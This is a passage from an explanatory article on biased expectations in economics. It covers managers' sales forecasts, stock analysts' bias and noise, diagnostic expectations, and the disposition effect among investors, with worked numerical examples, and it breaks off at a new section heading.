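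This changes the model's policy implications. In many rational-expectations models, a tax on layoffs does only harm, because it discourages useful moves. But in Barrero's model, the tax discourages overreaction and can raise consumer welfare by about 0.3%.

### What the estimates depend on

Adjustment costs matter most, and Barrero infers them from how employment responds to sales rather than from records of what firms spend on hiring and layoffs. He acknowledges that overreaction might be good for welfare if these costs mostly reflect inefficient regulation.

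The range for consumer welfare is wide because he could not observe what share of firms managers own. When all managers become rational, consumers gain 0.5% if managers own 5% of firms and 2.3% if they own half. Part of that gain comes at the expense of managers, who end up worse off as a group because wages rise and profits fall, but consumers gain more than managers lose. Any one firm would still gain by hiring a rational manager.

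Other assumptions probably make the estimates too low. In the model, managers can't bankrupt the firm with one bad decision, and there are no recessions for them to misjudge.

A model with different assumptions can reverse the conclusion about overprecision. Avalos, Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *Business Uncertainty in Developing and Emerging Economies*, surveyed 31,000 managers in 41 countries and found that their sales forecast ranges were too narrow in every country where later sales were available for comparison. Relative to the true uncertainty, the ranges were narrower in richer countries. In their model, firms can open and close, and a manager who recognises how uncertain the future is may keep a weak firm open in case business recovers, while an overprecise manager closes it. Overprecision then leaves stronger firms in the market and raises GDP per person. The survey evidence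 that managers are overprecise is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the economic effect.

### Italian managers who underreact

*A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* (Ma, Ropele and colleagues, 2020) compares Italian managers' forecasts with their firms' official accounts and finds the opposite conditional bias. The average error was again close to zero, at about −1%. But if a firm's sales beat the forecast by 10% one year, they tended to beat the next year's forecast by about 3%, so managers had not learned enough from the first surprise.

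In their model, this has a large effect on investment. The typical manager invests 10% less than a rational one would after fairly good news and 17% more after fairly bad news. Yet rational forecasts would raise the firm's value by only 0.65% and the economy's productivity by 0.08%.

The losses are so small partly because the cost of a mistake rises with the square of its size, as it does for Muth's farmers, so a mistake a tenth as large costs a hundredth as much. Managers who underreact also make fewer changes, which saves some adjustment costs, while Barrero's managers waste money on changes they later reverse. A tax on layoffs would be the wrong remedy for managers who already react too little.

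### Newer surveys, and firms that expect too much

The Bank of Canada has asked Canadian firms the five-scenario question since 2021. In *Do Firms’ Sales Expectations Hit the Mark?*, Gaboury, Utting and Suvankulov (2025) report that firms forecast sales growth of 5.4% on average, while actual growth averaged 4.1%. This gap of 1.3 points could be chance rather than over-optimism, because growth rates had a standard deviation of 33% across the 1,978 outcomes, which gives average growth a standard error of at least 0.7 points.

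The managers' ranges were again much too narrow, with their own probabilities implying an average standard deviation of 5.8%. Some of the actual variation in growth was foreseeable, but the forecasts account for only about 4% of its variance. Firms that forecast 10 percentage points more growth than others grew only about 6 points more, which could reflect either exaggeration or noise. Gaboury and colleagues conclude that Canadian firms are good at predicting their sales, which seems too favorable.

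Managers estimated these sales outcomes themselves, so careless answers could make their forecasts look worse than they were. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) avoided this problem in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* by working with a large American payments company. Between 2019 and 2024, 6,594 firms, half of them with no more than two employees, forecast how much revenue they would receive through the company over the next three months. Most could win a reward if their forecast was within 10% of the revenue the company recorded.

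Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. Using the previous quarter's sales as the forecast would have done slightly better. About 39% of outcomes fell outside the owner's range from lowest to highest, so careless reporting of sales can't be the main reason ranges look too narrow.

Unlike Barrero's managers, these owners were too optimistic on average. Their forecasts exceeded revenue by 16% and were too high in all ten rounds of the survey, through the pandemic and the recovery. Within the sample, larger firms were no less optimistic, so the difference may not be due to these firms being much smaller than Barrero's.

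The way the study scored forecasts may account for some of the bias. It divided each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so a firm whose revenue through the payments company fell to zero counted as 200% too optimistic. If 8% of firms closed or switched to another payments company and all the others forecast perfectly, the average bias would still be 16%. But larger rewards greatly reduced the bias, and it almost disappeared among owners who could win more than $200. Many owners could evidently forecast more realistically when it paid to do so.

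The rewards hardly changed the mean squared error, because the average bias of 16% accounted for only about 3% of it. Among firms that gave at least eight forecasts, a tenth overestimated revenue by an average of more than 51%, and another tenth underestimated it by more than 37%. Differences between firms' average errors accounted for 30% of the variance in errors. Chance alone would produce about 11% with 457 firms and 4,019 forecasts, so a good part of these differences is probably real.

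In some rounds, Bloom and colleagues asked a random half of the owners to look up their recent sales before forecasting, which added about 45 seconds to the survey. Those owners' forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic, but the improvement had disappeared by the next round. The owners passed up even this small, easy and immediate gain, although Muth had argued that the chance to profit from better forecasts would remove shared mistakes.

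To estimate what such mistakes cost, Bloom and colleagues built a simple model in which firms are as optimistic about their productivity as the owners were about revenue. The firms also use outdated information and expect changes in productivity to last longer than they do. They hold 16.5% more capital than rational firms would, and their profit per unit of capital is about 14% lower, so total profit barely changes (1.165 × 0.86 ≈ 1). The extra capital earns roughly what it costs, as it should when a firm is near its best size. But the model keeps the cost of capital fixed, and that cost would probably rise if every firm tried to hold 16.5% more.

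## Analysts and stock investors: too much optimism after good news

Stock analysts forecast company profits, and many investors rely on those forecasts to judge what a share is worth. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) tested the accuracy of analysts' forecasts by comparing them with forecasts that a computer made from public data.

The analysts' figures are consensus forecasts of profit per share for American companies outside finance, issued within 45 days of each company's annual results between 1990 and 2020. Several machine-learning programs predicted profits from each company's accounts and share price history, using patterns found in the previous five years of data. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

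The table gives mean squared errors as a percentage of the average squared profit per share:

| Years ahead | Analysts | Random forest | Assuming profit stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 26.2 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

The analysts' mean squared error is 29% lower than the computer's for forecasts one year ahead, but 69% higher for forecasts three years ahead. At three years, the analysts also do worse than someone who repeats the latest profit.

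### Information, bias and noise

Analysts know things that aren't in the accounts, such as what managers tell them. Let m be the best forecast from public data, z what the analysts' extra knowledge adds, and u the part of profit that nobody can foresee. Profit per share is then

x = m + z + u.

The analysts' forecast is F = m + b + z + n, where b is a systematic misreading of public data and n is noise, which is unrelated to any information. The computer's error is x − m = z + u, and the analysts' error is x − F = u − b − n. The pieces are uncorrelated, so squaring and averaging gives

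analysts' mean squared error − computer's mean squared error = average of b² + variance of n − variance of z.

These three terms are the analysts' bias, their noise and their information advantage. The bias term includes conditional bias.

To estimate the terms, de Silva and Thesmar remove the part of the forecasts and the profits that public data can predict. That leaves z + n in the forecasts and z + u in the profits. The covariance of these two remainders is the information advantage, and the rest of the variance in the forecast remainder is noise. If that variance is 10 and the covariance is 7, the noise is 3. They measure the bias by comparing the forecasts that public data predict with the profits that public data predict.

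Averaged over seven machine-learning methods, the estimates are:

| Years ahead | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |

These figures don't add up exactly to the gaps in the first table because this calculation divides profits by the share price. One year ahead, the analysts' information advantage is larger than their bias and noise combined. Three years ahead, bias and noise are almost four times as large as the information advantage. Far fewer companies have three-year forecasts, and those that do are larger and older. But bias and noise also grew with the horizon among companies that had all three forecasts.

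Oddly, the information advantage doesn't shrink at longer horizons, though a talk with managers should reveal more about next year than about the year after that. In the two economists' later estimates, the advantage shrinks rapidly as the horizon lengthens, while bias and noise still increase strongly.

The method also assumes that analysts give their extra information the right weight. Suppose z has a variance of 4, and analysts exaggerate it by half but add no noise. The forecast remainder then has a variance of 9 and a covariance with profits of 6, so the method gives a noise variance of 3 when the true value is zero. When de Silva and Thesmar relaxed this assumption, they found signs that analysts do exaggerate such information at longer horizons. Noise still grew with the horizon, but less steeply.

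### Why the noise doesn't all cancel

Even consensus forecasts can contain much noise, because the estimates count anything unrelated to information as noise, even if many analysts share it. For three-year forecasts, the estimated noise is 6.5 with a single analyst and would be 3.2 with infinitely many. By the formula for correlated guesses, that implies a correlation of about 0.5 between any two analysts' noise. For one-year forecasts, the figures are 1.8 and 0.4, which imply a correlation of about 0.2. So about half of the noise in a single analyst's three-year forecasts is shared error, which could affect share prices.

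Standard models of expectations, including many with biased forecasters, predict less noise in forecasts for more distant years. A forecaster who knows that profits tend to return to normal will predict something near normal for a distant year, however she interprets today's news. De Silva and Thesmar suggest instead that analysts mix the rational forecast with a rough default figure, partly based on current profit, and rely more on the default when profits are hard to predict. In their estimates, the default gets a weight of 5% one year ahead, 15% two years ahead and 22% three years ahead. The model also correctly predicts that analysts disagree more about distant years, a fact not used to estimate it. However, it assumes that people fall back on the default when forecasting is difficult, without explaining why.

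### When growing noise looks like overreaction

Growing noise lowers the slope in the regression of forecast errors on revisions, as typing slips do in inflation surveys. Enough noise can make the slope negative even if analysts underreact to news.

Suppose analysts take in only 80% of each piece of news, and that fully rational revisions would have a variance of 25. Their revisions then have a variance of 0.8² × 25 = 16, and the covariance between revisions and later errors is 0.8 × 0.2 × 25 = 4. Without noise, the slope is 4/16, or 0.25. If independent noise has a variance of 1 in the latest forecast and 3 in the earlier one, the slope becomes

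(4 − 1)/(16 + 1 + 3) = 0.15.

For a more distant year, let the noise variances be 8 and 16. The slope is now

(4 − 8)/(16 + 8 + 16) = −0.10.

Analysts underreact to news by the same amount in both cases, but an economist who looked only at the sign would conclude that they overreact when forecasting the distant year.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) derives a similar reversal from a model in which forecasters work from noisy data and deliberately moderate their forecasts to avoid being misled. Measurement noise matters more at longer horizons in this model, so the slope can be positive for near-term forecasts and negative for long-term ones. A theory based on bias would need a different amount of bias at each horizon to produce the same pattern.

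A negative slope for long-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence of overreaction. Share returns are a better test, because analysts don't set share prices. If noise affected only analysts' reported forecasts, their optimism about a company wouldn't predict its share returns.

### Favoured shares and their later returns

Many analysts forecast a company's annual profit growth over the next three to five years. The economist Rafael La Porta found in 1996 that shares with the highest growth forecasts later earned lower returns than shares with the lowest. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019), he and three colleagues added two more decades of data. They found that the tenth of shares with the highest growth forecasts returned about 3% over the following year, compared with about 15% for the tenth with the lowest forecasts.

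The analysts had some reason for their optimism. The companies they favoured had been growing quickly and were more likely than others to go on to grow exceptionally fast, but fewer did so than the forecasts implied.

The pattern also appears in the market as a whole. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) combined long-term growth forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the combined forecast was high, later profit growth tended to fall short of expectations and stock market returns tended to be lower. Because this optimism shows up in an average over hundreds of companies, it must be widely shared.

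Share prices can react too little to good news at first. Barberis (2018), in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume*, reviews evidence that when a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price jumps and then keeps rising for weeks. Shares that have done well over the past six to twelve months also tend to keep doing well, while those that have done well over three to five years tend to do badly afterwards. Investors seem to react too slowly to a single good result but expect too much after a long run of them.

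### What investors expect to earn

Profit forecasts are only indirect evidence about what shareholders believe. In a 2014 article, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of expectations for the stock market itself, using data collected between 1963 and 2011. Their sources included a Gallup poll of investors, a survey of chief financial officers and a count of optimistic and pessimistic investment newsletters.

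The six measures tended to rise and fall together. They were high after share prices had risen, and high readings tended to be followed by low returns. Respondents were therefore most hopeful when indicators such as the ratio of dividends to prices pointed to poor returns. Suppose a boom raises the average forecast return from 6% to 10%, while the true expected return falls to 4%. The average forecast error is then −6 percentage points.

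Careless answers can't easily explain this, because careless answers in separate surveys would not move together. But the six surveys cover many of the same years, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. Those decades included only a few large booms and crashes, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the link between expectations and later returns.

People don't always act on what they expect, either. In *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) review investor surveys and analyse how beliefs reacted to the tariff announcement of April 2025. They emphasise that investors' decisions respond systematically but only weakly to changes in their beliefs, and they find that investors persistently disagree. A two-point rise in the average expected return may therefore move much less money into shares than a standard model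 would predict, especially if the people who changed their minds don't trade.

### One forecast revision under diagnostic expectations

Bordalo and colleagues explain the optimism with diagnostic expectations, a model based on the psychology of stereotypes. People judge an outcome to be likely if it seems typical of the situation, and an outcome seems typical if the latest news has made it more likely than before. In the model,

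distorted probability = correct probability × (correct probability ÷ probability before the news)^θ,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With θ = 0 the beliefs are rational, and a larger θ means more overreaction.

Take a company whose profits will grow by either 20% or 5% a year. At first, the chance of fast growth is 20%. Then the company reports a good quarter, which correctly raises that chance to 40%. Fast growth is now twice as likely as before, while the chance of slow growth has fallen from 80% to 60%, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. With θ = 1, the weight on fast growth is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the weight on slow growth is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives the distorted probabilities:

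| | Chance of 20% growth | Chance of 5% growth | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| After the news, rational | 40% | 60% | 11% |
| After the news, diagnostic | 64% | 36% | 14.6% |

The forecast rises by 6.6 points when it should have risen by 3. Growth then averages 11%, so the average error is −3.6 points. If no more news arrives, the good quarter stops being new information. The chance of fast growth is still 40%, but it has not risen again, so forecasters no longer exaggerate it and the forecast falls to 11% without any bad news.

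The same rule makes people too gloomy after bad news, though in this example the two mistakes don't balance. Suppose a bad quarter would have cut the chance of fast growth to 10%. The diagnostic forecast would then be 5.7% instead of 6.5%, an error of only +0.8 points, because a chance of 20% has little room to fall. For the original 20% to be correct, good news must arrive a third of the time and bad news two thirds. The average error is then

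(−3.6 + 2 × 0.8)/3 ≈ −0.7 points,

so forecasts are too high on average as well as after good news. If growth followed a bell curve and news changed only its mean, the errors would average zero and the bias would be purely conditional.

If investors make the same mistake, they overprice the company's shares. Over five years, a company growing by 20% a year multiplies its profit by 2.49, and one growing by 5% multiplies it by 1.28. After the good quarter, the expected multiple is 1.76 with the correct probabilities and 2.05 with the distorted ones. If the share price is proportional to expected profit in five years, it is about 17% too high. Shareholders then earn about 3 percentage points a year less than they expected if the overpricing disappears over five years, and far less if it disappears in one.

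*What Hundreds of Economic News Events Say About Belief Overreaction* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2024) shows that the market as a whole can underreact to an event that contains both good and bad news, even when every investor overreacts to both parts. Suppose an announcement should raise share prices by 6% because it promises higher profits and lower them by 4% because it means higher interest rates. If investors exaggerate the good part by a fifth and the bad part by half, prices rise by 7.2 − 6 = 1.2%, when they should rise by 2%.

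### Could lower risk explain the low returns?

Low returns after high prices don't prove that anyone was mistaken. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $5 next year, growing by 2% a year after that, and investors require a return of 7%. The share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If shares then become safer and investors accept 6%, the price rises to 5/(0.06 − 0.02) = $125. Returns are lower from then on, but investors know this and accept it.

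Barberis describes several rational theories that can explain why the American stock market tends to return less after prices have been high relative to profits or dividends. Investors may rationally decide that an economic disaster has become less likely, or they may become more willing to take risks. High prices relative to dividends have not predicted faster dividend growth, so a rational explanation can't rely mainly on investors foreseeing higher dividends.

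But under these theories, investors should expect low returns when prices are high, and Greenwood and Shleifer's respondents expected high returns. One explanation is that people's feelings about risk affect their survey answers. An anxious investor may dwell on bad outcomes and give a figure below her true average forecast, then give a higher figure once she feels safer.

Changes in risk are a less convincing explanation for errors in profit forecasts, which anyone can compare with the profits companies later report. A fall in risk can justify a higher share price but not a profit forecast that is predictably too high. Bordalo and colleagues therefore emphasize that the same growth forecasts predict both disappointing profits and low returns. They argue that overreaction can explain major puzzles about share prices without any change in the returns investors require.

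It is hard to explain by risk alone why high growth forecasts predict low returns, but risk and excess optimism could both play a part. In a boom, analysts might become too optimistic while investors, for separate reasons, become more willing to take risks. Growth forecasts would then predict low returns without having caused them. Risk is a worse explanation for the gap in returns between individual shares, because fast-growing companies are usually riskier than established ones and should return more.

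### Do analysts believe their own forecasts?

Analysts may also publish forecasts they don't believe. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) reports earlier findings that analysts often issue overly optimistic recommendations to encourage small investors to trade, while giving useful information to fund managers they know. In *Analyst Incentives*, an MIT thesis, Green also questions the usual practice of treating published forecasts as statistical expectations.

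Incentives easily explain forecasts that are always too high. They could also explain extra optimism after good news, if popular shares bring in more trading business. They explain low returns less easily, because favoured shares would not be overpriced if investors recognised the exaggeration and discounted the forecasts accordingly. Many investors would have to believe the exaggerated forecasts. Prices would then still contain a shared error, but the investors would be making it, and the analysts may know better.

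The surveys of expected returns are useful here because they include investors and company executives with no shares to sell to the public. Their answers also followed past returns.

### Sensible learning or misreading luck?

Rational investors can look too optimistic in hindsight if they had to learn how a new industry would develop. Nobody in 1999 knew how long internet companies could keep growing, and a sensible estimate might have turned out far too high. Data on thousands of companies don't solve this problem when one surprise affects most of them, because a single boom is then closer to one observation than to thousands.

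A long record makes it easier to distinguish a real difference in returns from chance. Suppose the yearly difference between the least and most favoured shares has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and is independent from year to year. Over 35 years, the average difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so an average of 12 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Chance would be a more plausible explanation if a few exceptional years produced most of the difference.

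Comparing analysts who were barely right with those who were barely wrong gives more direct evidence. If an analyst forecasts a profit of $1.00 per share, a result of $1.00 rather than $0.99 is mostly luck and is almost no evidence about the company's future or her skill, so a rational learner would hardly react to the difference. *Are Expectations Misled by Chance?* reports that analysts became more optimistic if a company had barely met their forecast than if it had barely missed it. The results also suggest that this made their forecasts for the next quarter significantly less accurate. The study concerns quarterly profits, though, so it doesn't show how much of the optimism about long-term growth has the same cause.

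### Profits and sales with extreme values

*Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes* (De Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve stereotypes or dishonest forecasts. It argues that forecasters don't fully recognise how quickly extreme results fade. A company whose sales grow by 10% may well have a better product, but one whose sales double has more likely had a one-off gain, such as buying a competitor.

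Suppose nine in ten companies grow 10 points faster or slower than normal, and half of that difference lasts into the next year. The other tenth grow 30 points faster or slower than normal, and only a tenth of the difference lasts. The correct forecasts are then 5 points above normal after a good ordinary year and 3 points above normal after an extremely good one. A forecaster who uses one percentage for all companies does best with

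(0.9 × 10 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 × 3)/(0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 30²) = 54/180 = 30%.

She therefore forecasts 3 points after the ordinary year, which is 2 too low, and 9 points after the extreme year, which is 6 too high. The same rule makes her underreact to ordinary news and overreact to extreme news.

In about 122,000 observations of analysts' consensus forecasts of sales growth from 2000 to 2023, the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions was positive for the middle 80% of revisions and negative for the largest upward and downward ones. De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in individual forecasts, so averaging didn't create it. Experienced analysts showed it as much as others did.

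They then tested the idea in an online experiment in which 403 people each made 40 forecasts of a series with occasional extreme values. The slope was +0.97 for the middle fifth of revisions, which means underreaction, but about −0.49 for the lowest 40% and −0.44 for the highest 40%. For a comparison series without extreme values, the overall slope was −0.44 and did not clearly change with the size of the revision.

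The comparison supports the theory, but the theory doesn't explain all of the overreaction. People overreacted strongly to a series that had no extreme values to ignore, so they must have had another bias as well. Diagnostic expectations could be that bias, and both explanations can be true. The most favoured shares often belong to companies with exceptional recent growth, and both explanations predict too much optimism about such companies.

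Analysts seem to take some account of extreme values. The mixture that best fits their forecasts gives 71% weight to the rational forecast and 29% to one that treats all shocks as following a bell curve. Compared with the rational forecast, the bell-curve forecast alone would raise the mean squared error by only about 1%, and the mixture raises it by about 0.1%. A forecaster with a short record would do better with the simpler bell-curve rule, because she would need around 100 observations to estimate the more complicated rule well enough to forecast better with it. As with Muth's farmers, each analyst has little reason to correct such a small mistake.

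The bias may still affect prices if many investors share it. In an earlier version of the work, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar found that share returns tended to continue after ordinary gains and losses but to reverse after extreme ones. They concluded that investors who buy recent winners would earn considerably better returns for the risk they take if they left out the shares that had moved most.

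## Investors who will not sell at a loss

Investors are more likely to sell a share that has gained since they bought it than one that has lost. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named this tendency the disposition effect in 1985. Analysts who expect too much after good news make a forecasting error, but this well-documented mistake by investors may not involve a wrong forecast.

### Counting gains and losses

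Suppose an investor owns five shares and sells two of them today:

| Share | Price paid | Price today | Decision | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $50 | Sells | Realised gain |
| B | $20 | $26 | Keeps | Paper gain |
| C | $25 | $20 | Sells | Realised loss |
| D | $60 | $45 | Keeps | Paper loss |
| E | $30 | $27 | Keeps | Paper loss |

She sold one gain and one loss, which looks even-handed, but she had fewer gains to choose from. The usual measure therefore compares two proportions:

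share of gains realised = realised gains/(realised gains + paper gains) = 1/2 = 50%,

share of losses realised = realised losses/(realised losses + paper losses) = 1/3 = 33%.

Terrance Odean introduced this measure in 1998, using the trades of 10,000 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Barberis and Xiong (2009) report in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?* that he found investors realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a gain as a loss. Both percentages are high because Odean counted only days on which an investor sold something.

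Over the following year, the winning stocks that investors had sold returned an average of 3.4 percentage points more than the losing stocks they had kept.

### Tax, rebalancing and experience

Those returns count against the simplest defence, that investors sell winners because they know something bad about them. If they had known something bad, the winners they sold should have done worse than the losers they kept.

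Tax makes the behaviour harder to justify. If an investor pays 20% tax on gains, selling a share at a $200 profit costs her $40 in tax, while selling one at a $200 loss saves her $40 if she has other gains to set it against, so she should prefer to sell the losing share. Investors did so in December, when the American tax year was about to end. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Ignatius, 1999), a summary of Odean's article, cites a theoretical result that tax-motivated selling should build up gradually from January if trading is costly. The wait until December suggests that investors needed a deadline to accept their losses.

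Rebalancing is a more plausible defence, but it does not fully explain the effect. When a share doubles in price, it may become too large a part of a portfolio, and a careful investor would sell some of her holding. She would rarely need to sell all of it, yet Odean still found a strong disposition effect when he looked only at sales of entire holdings. Many losing shares have also fallen to low prices, and low-priced shares cost more to trade, but Ignatius adds that this does not explain the effect either.

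Feng and Seasholes (2005), in *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?*, followed individual Chinese investors over time. Sophistication and trading experience together eliminated the investors' reluctance to realise losses, but reduced their tendency to realise gains by only 37%. Barberis and Xiong cite evidence that American fund managers also show a disposition effect, though a weaker one.

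### A wrong forecast or a painful sale?

One explanation is that investors expect losers to bounce back. In an experiment published in 1988, the psychologist Paul Andreassen found that people traded shares as if they expected recent price changes to reverse. Odean's return figures show that the losers did worse, which makes this belief wrong on average but doesn't rule out that investors held it. If they did, the disposition effect would come from a bias in expectations, much like the biases in inflation and profit forecasts.

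The other explanation is that investors forecast well enough but hate to sell at a loss. It draws on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome by how much they gain or lose relative to a reference point, such as the price they paid, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Economists call that second feature loss aversion. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments that the value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

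v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain,

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each further dollar gained or lost matter a little less than the one before, so people are cautious when ahead and willing to gamble when behind.

Consider two investors who own the same share, now at $100. Both correctly believe that it is equally likely to go to $120 or $80. One paid $80 for it and the other paid $120. If each feels the gain or loss at the moment of sale, their choices have these values:

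| Price paid | Sell now | Keep, then sell |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20^0.88 = 14.0 | ½ × 40^0.88 = 12.8 |
| $120 | −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4 | ½ × (−2.25 × 40^0.88) = −28.9 |

The first investor sells and the second keeps the share, although both have the same correct expectations about its future. The second would keep it even if he correctly expected it to lose up to 1.7% of its value.

An economic model can therefore fail even when everyone's forecasts are unbiased. Barberis explains that the traditional model of finance assumes both that people form rational beliefs and that they use them to get the most satisfaction from what they will be able to consume. Apart from tax, the price an investor once paid does not affect future consumption, so the model predicts that both investors will make the same choice. Survey evidence that their forecasts were accurate would not make that prediction correct.

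### A gap in the preference account

The example assumes that these investors already own the share. But someone with this value function would not have bought it, because an even chance of gaining or losing $20 has a value of about −8.7. A loss-averse person buys only if the share offers a high average return, and Barberis and Xiong showed that this requirement can reverse the prediction.

In one example, a share rises 35% or falls 20% every six months with equal probability. An investor buys $1,000 of it and feels his total gain or loss only at the end of the year. After a rise, he is $350 ahead. The value function is nearly straight over gains, so he wants as much of the share as he can hold without risking an overall loss. With the 1992 numbers, that is about $1,700 worth, and he has $1,350, so he buys more. After a fall, he is $200 behind, and about $690 worth is enough to put him slightly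 ahead if the share recovers. He has $800, so he sells some. Buying after a rise and selling after a fall is the opposite of the disposition effect.

Barberis and Xiong found this reversal for many combinations of average return and trading frequency. Their model produced the disposition effect more reliably if investors felt each gain or loss when they sold, as in the first example. This assumption departs further from standard economics, because a paper loss and a realised loss leave an investor equally poor.

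Models of this kind can also overstate investors' reluctance to sell at a loss. *Realization Utility with Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2014) uses a similar model with the 1992 exponent and an investor who discounts the future at 8% a year. In this model, he never chooses to sell at a loss unless he has almost no loss aversion. Odean's investors, however, realised nearly a tenth of their available losses on the days they traded.

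### Tests that separate the two explanations

The economists Martin Weber and Colin Camerer ran an experiment in which people traded six shares. Some shares were more likely to rise than others, so a share that had risen was usually the better bet. Participants still tended to sell winners and keep losers. But when the experimenters sold everyone's shares automatically after each round and let people buy them back, this tendency became much weaker, according to the encyclopedia article *Disposition effect*. Anyone who believed the losers would recover should have bought them back, so most of the reluctance seems to have been about the act of selling.

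Evidence from real trades is less clear. If investors like selling at a profit, they should be noticeably more willing to sell a share that is 1% up than one that is 1% down. Investors who act on beliefs about a share's future have little reason to change their behavior at exactly the price they paid. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) looked for a jump in selling at that price among American investors and found little sign of one. People sold more readily when their gains or losses were large, which could happen if big price moves make them change their minds about a share.

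*Prospect Theory and Disposition Effect* covers all share trades by Finnish households from January 1995 to May 2000. Selling jumps at zero profit in these data, which favours the preference account. But prospect theory also implies that investors become less inclined to sell as a gain or loss grows, and the Finnish households did not. Neither explanation fits the trading records well on its own, and the experiment is better evidence that preferences play a part.

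### The rest of the portfolio matters

Most of these theories treat each share separately. Engelberg, Henriksson and Williams (2018), in *The Portfolio-Driven Disposition Effect*, asked whether the investor's other shares make a difference. They used the records of about 78,000 American households from 1991 to 1996. On any given day, an investor had a 0.29% chance of selling a share at a gain and a 0.22% chance of selling one at a loss. The gap depended heavily on how the other shares had done:

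| Rest of the portfolio | How much likelier investors were to sell a gain than a loss, all days | Same, only days with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| All portfolios | 32% | 37% |
| At a gain | 6% | 13% |
| At a loss | 93% | 96% |

The disposition effect nearly disappears when the rest of the portfolio is at a gain, as it was in 64% of the observations. The change is mainly in how often investors sold winners. They sold losers at about the same rate whether the rest of the portfolio was at a gain or a loss.

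This is hard to explain by beliefs, since a loss on one share is no obvious reason to expect less from another, and equally hard to explain by a simple dislike of selling at a loss. Engelberg and colleagues suggest that paper losses make people unhappy and that they sell a winner to feel better. Consistent with this, they found that investors were most likely to leave the proceeds in cash when they had sold a winner from a losing portfolio, whereas someone who was rebalancing would have bought other shares. The effect was also stronger for sales of entire holdings, as in Odean's data.

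Selling mostly winners can in turn distort beliefs, so a preference that starts with no forecasting error can end up producing one. Suppose an investor has five shares that are each up $200 and five that are each down $300. If she sells the winners and keeps the losers, she has made money on every sale, although she is down $500 overall. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) find that customers of a Dutch bank who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability. They found the same pattern in experiments, where it also led people to take more risk.

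*Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) reviews several recent studies in which investors with a stronger disposition effect also lost more money. But less skilled investors may be more prone both to the effect and to losing money, so the losses need not all come from selling the wrong shares.

### Do the mistakes cancel in share prices?

Researchers have found the disposition effect in the United States, Finland, China and Israel, so it does not average out across investors as noise would. But every share sold has a buyer, who has no gain or loss on it yet. Whether the price is wrong depends on what the buyer requires to buy the share.

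In a 2005 article, Mark Grinblatt and Bing Han modelled such a market. In a simplified version, everyone knows that a share is worth F. Ordinary investors each want to hold 1 + b(F − P) shares when the price is P. Investors with the disposition effect want

1 + b(F − P) + bk(R − P),

where R is the average price they paid and k is the strength of the effect. When P is above R, they have a gain and want to hold less. If they make up a fraction m of all investors and there is one share per investor, demand equals supply when

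P = (F + mkR)/(1 + mk).

Suppose half the investors have the disposition effect, with k = 1. They all paid $100 a share, which was its value at the time, and then good news raises the value to $120. Their selling holds the price down to (120 + 50)/1.5 = $113.30. If half of their shares change hands at that price, the average price paid rises to $106.70 and the share price rises to $115.60. After another round of trading, the share price is $117. It drifts towards $120, and anyone who saw the good news could have predicted the drift.

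Every investor in this market knows the share is worth $120, so nobody's forecast is biased. Yet the share's returns are predictable, which under rational expectations should happen only if risk has changed. Ordinary investors reduce the mispricing by buying, and if they made up 90% of the market, the first price would be about $118. They don't buy enough to eliminate the mispricing because holding more of one share is risky.

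In the same model, prices fall too slowly after bad news. A share whose value drops from $100 to $80 would at first fall only to $86.70. An index containing both shares would be priced correctly, because one is $6.70 too cheap and the other $6.70 too expensive. These errors cancel only if good and bad news are balanced. After a general boom, most shareholders have gains, so the index would be too low.

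Grinblatt and Han used past prices and trading volumes to estimate the average gain or loss of each American share's owners. Shares whose owners had large gains tended to do better afterwards. Once the economists accounted for owners' gains, a share's past return no longer helped predict its future return. They concluded that the disposition effect could explain momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because their estimate of owners' gains also depends on past prices.

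In Taiwan, however, investors' reluctance to realise losses did not produce momentum in share prices, according to a five-year study summarised by CXO Advisory, an investment research service. The study found this reluctance even among short sellers, who profit when prices fall. Perhaps other investors offset its effect by chasing past performance. A bias that nearly everyone shares can apparently have little effect on prices if another bias has the opposite effect.

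### Flat sellers in Boston

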